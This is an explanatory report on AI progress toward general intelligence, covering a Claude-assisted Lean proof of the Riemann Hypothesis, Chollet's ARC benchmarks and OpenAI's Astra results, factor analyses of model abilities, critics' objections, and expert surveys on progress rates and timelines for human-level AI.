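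Two university mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Two older checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full compile and two independent kernels (the small programs that check the logic) found no errors. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic produced with Claude five days after the announcement, and six kernels accepted it.

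The verdicts come from the kernels, not from Anthropic's Claude Code, which both men used to run their checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that kernels are old-fashioned, literal programs with little in common with a language model. A bug in one kernel is also unlikely to appear in another written separately. Anthropic floated on the stock market in the same week, so it had a strong reason to want good news, but its motives don't affect whether a kernel accepts a proof.

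Human understanding is well behind. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter derivation from 2 December, does not derive one necessary bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* lists two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Both were also produced largely with AI, and no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either at the time.

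International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The conditions include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The lack of a decision is no reason to think the proof is wrong. The theorem is very probably true and proved, even though nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

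The result is harder to interpret as evidence about generality. It is a record on one task, so strictly it raises only the best-per-task score, as Deep Blue's victory did. But Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, while people also use Claude, a language model, to write programs and answer letters. The same kind of training produced all of these abilities. Alpöge used an internal version, and outsiders cannot tell how good that version is at other tasks.

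He also contributed substantially. By his account, he chose the approach, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in areas where he is not an expert. We therefore can't tell from the proof what Claude would have done without a gifted mathematician directing it. But the proof contradicts the idea that language models can only repeat what is in their training data, because that data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

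### Why no yardstick reaches back to the 1970s

All of these measures are recent. Epoch's index and Hendrycks and colleagues' score begin in practice with GPT-4 in 2023. METR's series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and the Winograd competition was held in 2016. The chess ratings cover a much longer period, but only for chess.

Epoch's method of linking tests can't easily extend the record further back, because it needs systems that took several of the same tests and got middling scores on them. Hardly any such systems existed before about 2018. A chess program could not take a reading test, and SHRDLU could talk only about its blocks. Researchers could write a very easy general test and run old programs on it, but someone would have to adapt each program by hand, and it would be hard to tell whether the score reflected the program's intelligence or that of the person who adapted it.

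Modern tests would not measure progress in the earlier period either. Nearly every program from 1975 to 2010 would score zero or do no better than guessing on all of them, so the graph would be flat whether or not the programs had improved. The view that general AI was close to flat in those decades has to rest on what the broadest programs of the time could do, such as CadiaPlayer with unfamiliar games and Watson with trivia. ELIZA, from the 1960s, is a rare case of an early program taking the same test as modern language models under the same conditions, and it did slightly better than GPT-4o.

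## Is this progress toward general intelligence, or many narrow skills in one system?

The best AI systems of 2026 are more than collections of narrow skills, because they can work out the rules of unfamiliar games with no more practice than people need. But these games are small and tidy, and there is little evidence that any system can keep learning a job for months, as an employee does. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that how a system learns matters, because a high score on a task reveals little about intelligence unless one knows how the system got it.

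### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's designers wrote in thousands of chess features, and AlphaZero's had it play itself millions of times. Neither system's skill shows that it could handle a task its designers had not prepared it for.

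Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A machine can play well without that ability if its designers did the learning. Chollet concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to learn a broad range of new tasks.

He therefore defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form,

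$$\text{intelligence}\approx\operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\text{value}\times\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors measure how much of the solution the system contains before it starts to learn, and experience measures how much relevant new information it gets from practice. Both are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The value term lets a researcher give more weight to tasks that matter to people.

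Generalization difficulty is high when the solution differs a lot from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. In Chollet's example, a program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

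Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.3 of experience and the second needs 0.7, their scores are 1 and 0.5. The second counts as half as intelligent because it needed twice as much information (priors plus experience) to reach the same skill.

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. The formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. Chollet said that other definitions of intelligence may be valid.

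Under his definition, even a language model that had read the entire Web could still score very well by quickly mastering something unlike anything it had read. Whatever the model learned from the Web about a task counts as priors, so it earns little credit for work it has seen many times. But knowledge that does not help with the task hardly counts against it.

### An ARC puzzle

To test this, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only what some psychologists think people know innately about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry, with no language or school knowledge.

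The puzzle below is a small version of one that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes. B is a blue square, R is a red square, and each dot is an empty square.

```
EXAMPLE INPUT        EXAMPLE OUTPUT       NEW INPUT
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .      . . . . B . . .
. . R R . . . .      . . B B . . . .      . . . . . . . .
B . R R . . . B      B B B B B B B B      . R R . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .      . R R . R R R .
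. . . . . R R .      . . . . . R R .      . . . . R R R .
. . . . . R R .      . . . . . R R .      . . . . B . . .
```

The rule is that a blue line joins the two blue squares, and any rectangle it crosses turns blue. In the new grid the line runs down, so the right rectangle turns blue and the left one stays red. Most people work this out almost at once, although they have never seen the puzzle before.

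### Versions 1 and 2

Language models did very badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison quotes. Programs built for the contest did better, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that language models could not become general by growing larger, and he dismissed some of their apparent progress as brittle fixes for particular weaknesses.

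In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said all intuitions about AI would need updating.

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, and the extra computation was another reason to doubt what its result showed. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a program can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This works because the program can check each guess against the puzzle's examples, whereas most problems in life offer no way to test a solution in advance. The argument is fair, but there are so many possible combinations that a solver still needs some sense of which ones to try.

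Chollet's organisation released the second version in March 2025, partly to make trial and error less useful. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for plain language models and less than 10% for reasoning systems, although each task had been solved by at least two people. The best entry in that year's contest, which limited computing power, reached 24%. In February 2026, about a year after the launch, Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, without that limit.

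### Version 3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the player sees a simple game and can take certain actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. Counting actions is close to what Chollet's formula requires, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

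In March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's way of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize ran the model at six settings for how much it reasons, with the following results.

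| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game is solvable by people, not that a typical person does well on all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

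### What the two harnesses measure

According to the same OpenAI article, from July 2026, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of earlier moves with brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest parts once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

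OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later adopted a second, similar harness and found an even larger effect with Astra. Much of the apparent inability to learn the games therefore came from being unable to remember them under those conditions. This may also explain the odd result in the table, where no reasoning beats low reasoning on the standard harness. A model that does no private reasoning might reason in its visible notes instead, which the harness keeps.

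TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with OpenAI's memory management and no reasoning, Astra beat its best result on the standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

But the headline goes too far. The second harness contains no knowledge of the games, and with similar help Sol got only 38.3% on the public games. The games were different, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about 60 points. Both the model and its memory had improved.

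There are reasons to use either harness. The people who took the test could remember their own reasoning, so the second harness tests the model under conditions closer to theirs. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a true AGI should manage with the notes it chooses to write. An employer would probably care more about the score from the second harness, since customers can use the same memory management.

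The efficiency results are the most relevant to Chollet's definition. With OpenAI's memory management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test's makers had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but they now say a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules.

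Some of this skill may still have come from training on similar games. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that the test would last about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if the large laboratories targeted it directly. It lasted about six months, and outsiders do not know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Practice on thousands of them could teach a model how such games usually work, even if it never saw any of the private ones. Human testers may have played many video games too, but surely not thousands of this type.

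Chollet's view of AI progress has changed accordingly. In 2024, before o3, he said OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models, a complaint Afifi-Sabet repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declines to call it AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

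His 2024 argument may still be right about models that only predict text. Astra and o3 were also trained with reinforcement learning and could reason at length, so they are not quite the systems he was criticising. But they were developed from language models, and anyone who took him to mean that this line of research could never handle new problems would have been proved wrong within four months.

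### Do different abilities rise together?

Another way to look for general intelligence is to ask whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, usually called $g$. A simple model of the idea is

$$x_{m,b}=\lambda_b\,g_m+\varepsilon_{m,b}$$

where $x_{m,b}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{m,b}$ covers everything else. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 for two benchmarks, their scores should have a correlation of 0.64.

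David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested this in a 2024 paper in the journal *Intelligence*, using 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and a general factor fitted the scores well. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto also found that year that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the differences among dozens of models on standard benchmarks. This is why an index like Epoch's can summarize each model's performance fairly well with one number.

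A 2023 study found that models' abilities were less unified. Ryan Burnell, José Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the results better than one. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. With only 29 models, the exact number of factors is uncertain.

Even a very strong general factor would not show that the models have a general ability. If each model were ten unrelated programs, and a bigger budget improved all ten, a cheap model might score 20 on every task, a medium one 50 and an expensive one 80. Scores on any two tasks would then be perfectly correlated, although no program helped any other. Size could have the same effect in language models. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns, but left open whether the factor reflects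 intelligence or merely achievement.

Shared training data is another possible cause. Most developers train on much of the same Web, so a company that collects more text and cleans it better will improve its model at law, history and chemistry together. Developers also work on all the popular benchmarks at once. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a general dimension in Epoch's data in 2025, raised this explanation himself. His second dimension picked out models that were good at using tools but weaker at mathematics and vision. He named it "Claudiness" because that description fit Anthropic's Claude models so well.

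An experiment that changes one ability and measures the others is more informative than these correlations. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues gave one model extra training in mathematics only. The model also improved on tasks outside mathematics when they used reinforcement learning, but it often got worse at them when they had it imitate worked solutions. So training in one subject can produce a skill that a model uses in others, unlike in a collection of separate programs, but whether it does depends on the training method.

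### Objections to calling current systems general

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computing, linguistics and cognitive science at the University of California San Diego. They argued that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They said general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across many subjects, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a human-like mind. They wrote this when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was close to zero, so they were not relying on Astra.

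Critics object that these systems' abilities are very uneven. A model that can help prove a famous theorem may write poor prose or fail at a job that an office junior finds easy. The *Nature* article replies that no person is good at everything either, and that nobody thought Einstein lacked general intelligence because he could not speak Mandarin. This is a good answer to anyone who demands mastery of every subject, but it is less convincing about learning, because Einstein could presumably have learned Mandarin. A weakness counts against a model mainly when practice and instruction do not remove it.

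Some test questions also leak into the training data, which can inflate scores because models remember the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models did hardly any worse. Leakage can't explain success on games that are not public, or a proof that nobody had written before. The ARC games are not perfectly secret, since the testers have to send them to a company's computers to test its model, but there is no sign that OpenAI trained on them.

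The objection that models learn little once they are in use is harder to answer. This weakness is behind GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Defenders reply that notes and summaries can partly make up for it, and Astra's games support them up to a point. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it still had to make. Nearly all its remaining failures disappeared when it could also keep its reasoning.

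However, a job lasts for years, much longer than a game of hundreds of moves. A new accountant gradually learns which clients pay late, which figures need checking and what the manager dislikes, and much of this never gets written down. Notes might be enough if the model wrote down the right things and could find them later, but no result described here tests that over months. On present evidence, uncertainty about this kind of long-term learning remains the best reason to doubt that current systems are general in Goertzel and Pennachin's sense.

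Physical skill is also weak, though it has improved. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is useful work outside a laboratory, but the system still failed about once in every 25 attempts at a single, repetitive job. Sorting parts is also still a long way from reaching into a pocket and taking out a set of keys, which Rodney Brooks could not design a robot to do in 2011.

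The *Nature* article argues that intelligence does not need a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but was obviously intelligent. Defining AGI by cognitive tasks does leave out strength and dexterity. But Hawking had moved normally as a child and young man, and he understood the physical world well. Robots fail partly because they misjudge what they see and what will happen when they touch it, which are cognitive failures.

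### Marcus, LeCun and the AAAI survey

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, accepts that the latest systems are a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the reports impressive and takes Astra's shorthand as vindication of his long-held view that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules. Astra writes such models, and he says the key question is how robustly it can do so. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work.

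Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*. The criteria include following the plot of a new film, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Hardly any person could meet all ten, so they are a strange standard for judging whether a machine is as general as an ordinary adult, though a reasonable one for judging whether it can do everything the best people do.

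Yann LeCun makes a more fundamental criticism. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company based on a different approach. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, and use those predictions to plan. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and he argues that most knowledge of the physical world is not in text.

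He has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each step and can never recover, its chance of finishing $n$ steps correctly is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would complete a thousand steps correctly only 37% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that models cannot recover is false, because those trained by reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back. METR has measured models completing longer tasks over time, as we would expect if they make fewer errors, correct more of them, or both. The state of robotics suggests that his point about physical knowledge has held up better.

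Many others shared LeCun's view. A March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

This figure reflects where respondents expect current methods to end up, although people often cite it as evidence that AI has stalled. A researcher could think that systems have become far more general since 2012 and still expect them to need a new idea before they reach human level. That view is a careful use of Dreyfus's argument about the first-step fallacy, and it is a version of the distance reading rather than the capability reading. The survey also predates GPT-5, Astra and most of the results on versions 2 and 3 of ARC. "Current approaches" is vague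 too, so some respondents may have meant larger text predictors while others included models that reason and use tools. A new survey with the same wording would show whether the recent results have changed many minds.

### Disputes about facts and about definitions

Some of these people would still disagree even if they had the result of every possible experiment, because they define AGI differently. By the *Nature* article's standard, Astra would be generally intelligent because it is competent across many subjects. ARC Prize could accept all the same test scores and still disagree, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Whether AGI needs a body, or must match an ordinary adult or a Nobel laureate, is also a matter of definition. So is much of the argument about whether it arrived in September 2026, and an announcement that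 it has arrived is uninformative unless the speaker defines AGI.

Evidence could settle other disagreements, which are about facts. LeCun predicts that systems built on language models will not reach human-level understanding of the physical world, and tests with robots may confirm or refute this. Marcus predicts trouble with open-ended work, which researchers can test without agreeing on what to call the system. They can also vary the training to see whether skill in one subject helps in another, as Huan and colleagues did.

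Whether Astra is only a collection of narrow skills is also mostly a factual question. If it were, it should do badly at games whose rules it has to discover, but it does better than most people. This is strong evidence that it has some general ability to learn within a short, well-defined task. To test longer learning in a similar way, researchers could put a system and some new employees in the same unfamiliar job, give them the same instruction, and compare how much each had improved after six months.

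## What rate of progress do AI researchers report?

AI researchers report much faster progress than they did a decade ago. Since 2022, they have moved their expected date for human-level AI about seventeen years earlier. In the early 2010s, veteran researchers typically estimated that their subfield had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. These estimates are only opinions, but they are a more direct guide than any test score to how much of that distance has been covered.

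### Hanson's survey of veterans

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, started collecting researchers' estimates of AI progress after a 2012 conference on probabilistic methods. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls that the most impressive demonstration was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true. He then asked how far the field had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. His own answer for work on probability was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

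Over the next five years he put the same question to people he met at talks and workshops.

| Respondent and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
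| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
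| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Two respondents also assessed constraint satisfaction (problems such as fitting classes into a timetable). Boi Faltings said programs had already passed human ability twenty years earlier, while Kautz said they were at human level then and had since passed it.

Hanson sensibly asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can draw a field's boundaries around whatever went well. His sample is much weaker than his question, since it consists of about fifteen people he happened to meet. One of them, Meese, studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines see.

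AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, has published two conflicting accounts of what these people said about acceleration. According to the summary in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent observed any. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* lists four who said progress was getting faster, two who said it was slowing down, three who saw no change and six who gave no answer. Hanson's dated entries and the table on the first page support the second count. Dollar was the only respondent to report acceleration until July 2015, so the summary's count is probably left over from an early version.

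The dates of the answers are more informative than the count. Everyone Hanson asked in 2012 saw no acceleration. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, whom he asked in 2015 and 2016, all saw it, but only from about 2011 onward, when deep neural networks began to win at speech and image recognition. Four people out of nine is weak evidence, but a survey that began in 2012 could hardly have caught the change any earlier.

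### The 2016 survey and the effect of experience

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked there. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from its state at that time to roughly human-level software performance on its tasks. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding those of 100% or more. Of all respondents, 67% said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

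To turn an answer into a waiting time, AI Impacts assumed that progress continues at the average rate the respondent had seen. If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years, the whole distance takes $T/f$ years, so the remaining wait is

$$W=\frac{T}{f}-T$$

from the date of the answer. An answer of 5% over twenty years gives 400 years in total and 380 still to go. Someone who gave that answer in 2012 would have had 372 years left in 2020, which is exactly the median for Hanson's respondents.

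| Respondents | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, at least 20 years in the field | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

More experienced researchers gave answers that imply longer waits. This pattern is fairly clear when comparing the 69 newcomers with the 38 people who had at least ten years in the field. The figure of 142 years is much less reliable, because it comes from eight people and replacing one or two could move it by decades. Experience can't explain the whole difference between the surveys, because the answers from Hanson's veterans still imply a wait 230 years longer than those from the 2016 veterans. Hanson asked about areas that the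 later survey did not cover, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, and some of his respondents answered before the advances of the mid-2010s.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans were averaging it with slower decades that newcomers never saw. Or newcomers may have overestimated the significance of recent gains.

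The first explanation is enough to produce a large gap even if nobody is biased. Suppose a field starts twenty years ago at 0 on a scale where 100 is human level. It moves a quarter of a point a year for fifteen years, then two points a year for five, reaching 13.75. A researcher who has been there for all twenty years correctly reports 13.75% progress, which implies another 125 years at that average pace. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 10 of the 96.25 points that remained when she started, which implies another 43 years. They agree about what happened, but her forecast is better if the recent pace lasts.

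The reports of acceleration and the dates in Hanson's survey support this explanation. The second explanation is harder to test with these data. Newcomers have some reason to think the subject they just chose is going well, and people may overrate whatever they have worked on. A third possibility is that newcomers join the subfields that are moving fastest. In 2016 many students were going into deep learning and few into knowledge representation, so newcomers and experienced researchers may have been accurately describing different subjects. I expect all three effects contribute, with real acceleration the largest, because it is the only one that most respondents reported.

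### From a percentage to a date

Hanson concluded from his first answers that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" at current rates. The result depends heavily on whether the rate stays constant. At 5% in twenty years, a field moves at an average of 0.25 percentage points a year and needs 380 years for the remaining 95. If the rate instead starts at 0.25 points and doubles every $D$ years, the progress made after $t$ years is

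$$0.25\times\frac{D}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/D}-1\right)$$

and the field reaches human level when this equals 95.

| Rate of progress | Years to cover the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| Constant | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 76 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 48 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 29 |

Even slow acceleration cuts the wait by three centuries. The last figure is probably too long, because a field that doubles its rate every five years would already have been doing so. Most of its 5% would then be recent, so its current rate would be about 0.74 points a year, and it would need only 21 more years. Nobody in either survey gave a doubling time, so none of these figures is a forecast. They show that an expert's percentage is little help in estimating the date without a good estimate of how the rate is changing, and the experts described that change in only a word or two.

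Critics of Hanson's method have also objected that a straight-line projection ignores growth in resources. Over the twenty years his respondents were describing, the computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold. Projecting the same rate of progress for another 372 years means assuming that this growth continues too. At historical rates of economic growth and falling computing prices, the computation in the largest training run would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over that period. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, so the run that reached human level would take about $10^{76}$. By any reasonable estimate, all the nervous systems that have ever evolved performed vastly less computation than that, and evolution still produced human intelligence.

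The critics infer that experts' percentages must rise faster as resources grow. Savings behave the same way. Someone who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year has $100,000 after 48 years, a tenth of the way to a million. She reaches the million only 24 years later, though a straight-line projection would predict another 435. Intelligence may be similar. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and their brains are only a few times smaller than ours, yet few researchers would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 99% of the way.

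If computing power is what limits progress, this is a strong argument against waits of several centuries. Someone who thinks the field lacks an essential idea can reply that no amount of computation would supply it, so the absurd total doesn't rule out a long wait. The argument also casts doubt on the shorter extrapolations, because if progress depends on growing resources, it may slow when their growth does. Training compute for notable systems grew more than fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, and thirty more years of that would multiply it by about $10^{18}$, which nobody could pay for.

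### How the slow subfields have done since

Some of the answers are now old enough to check. Cardie's answer of 20% in twenty years for language is one percentage point a year, which would have added about 13 points between 2013 and 2026. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with her and told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable but deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models now answer professional examination questions in dozens of subjects. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models produced at least minimally acceptable work roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter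 of 2025.

These percentages are success rates, so they are not directly comparable with Cardie's. A model that fails more than a quarter of the time also falls short of a fully competent employee. But it is hard to believe that language processing has covered only another 13% of the distance since 2013.

AI has also improved a great deal at analogical reasoning, which Mitchell put at 5%. She had worked on puzzles with strings of letters, such as what *ijk* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems, including some letter puzzles like these. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tried similar problems with a scrambled alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse, so the models had partly relied on familiar sequences. Recent models solve most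 of the ARC puzzles, which also require analogies and are better evidence of a general skill because the test puzzles are private.

Computer-assisted training is harder to judge, because it is unclear what human level would mean. Hall's answer of less than 1% described programs that took students through fixed exercises. A language model can answer students' own questions and rephrase its explanations. In a 2025 trial with Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class that used active teaching methods. Success in a few lessons with motivated students doesn't show that an AI tutor can match a teacher who has to manage a class for a year, but less than 1% per twenty years looks like far too low an estimate of progress.

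Dollar's low estimate for robotic grasping has held up better. Robots can do some repetitive sorting on production lines, but they still can't match human hands across ordinary household and factory work. The subfields that needed text or images from the Web have advanced fastest, while those that need physical skill have lagged, and a single percentage for all of AI would hide this difference.

### Expected dates for human-level AI

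A more direct method is to ask researchers when they expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as AI Impacts has now done four times. According to the wording quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when the chance of this reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the results can reasonably be compared over time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives the results of all four surveys, including the latest, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

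| When researchers answered | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The year in which researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved twelve years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. If human-level AI had always seemed a fixed number of years away, as an old joke has it, the expected year would have moved later with each survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the shift, although the surveys include no question about why respondents hold their views.

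The 2016 figure depends on how one summarises the answers. AI Impacts elsewhere gives 2056, the median answer to one version of the question. The 2016 fractional-progress answers imply the same date, but this agreement is less significant because other versions of the question gave different dates.

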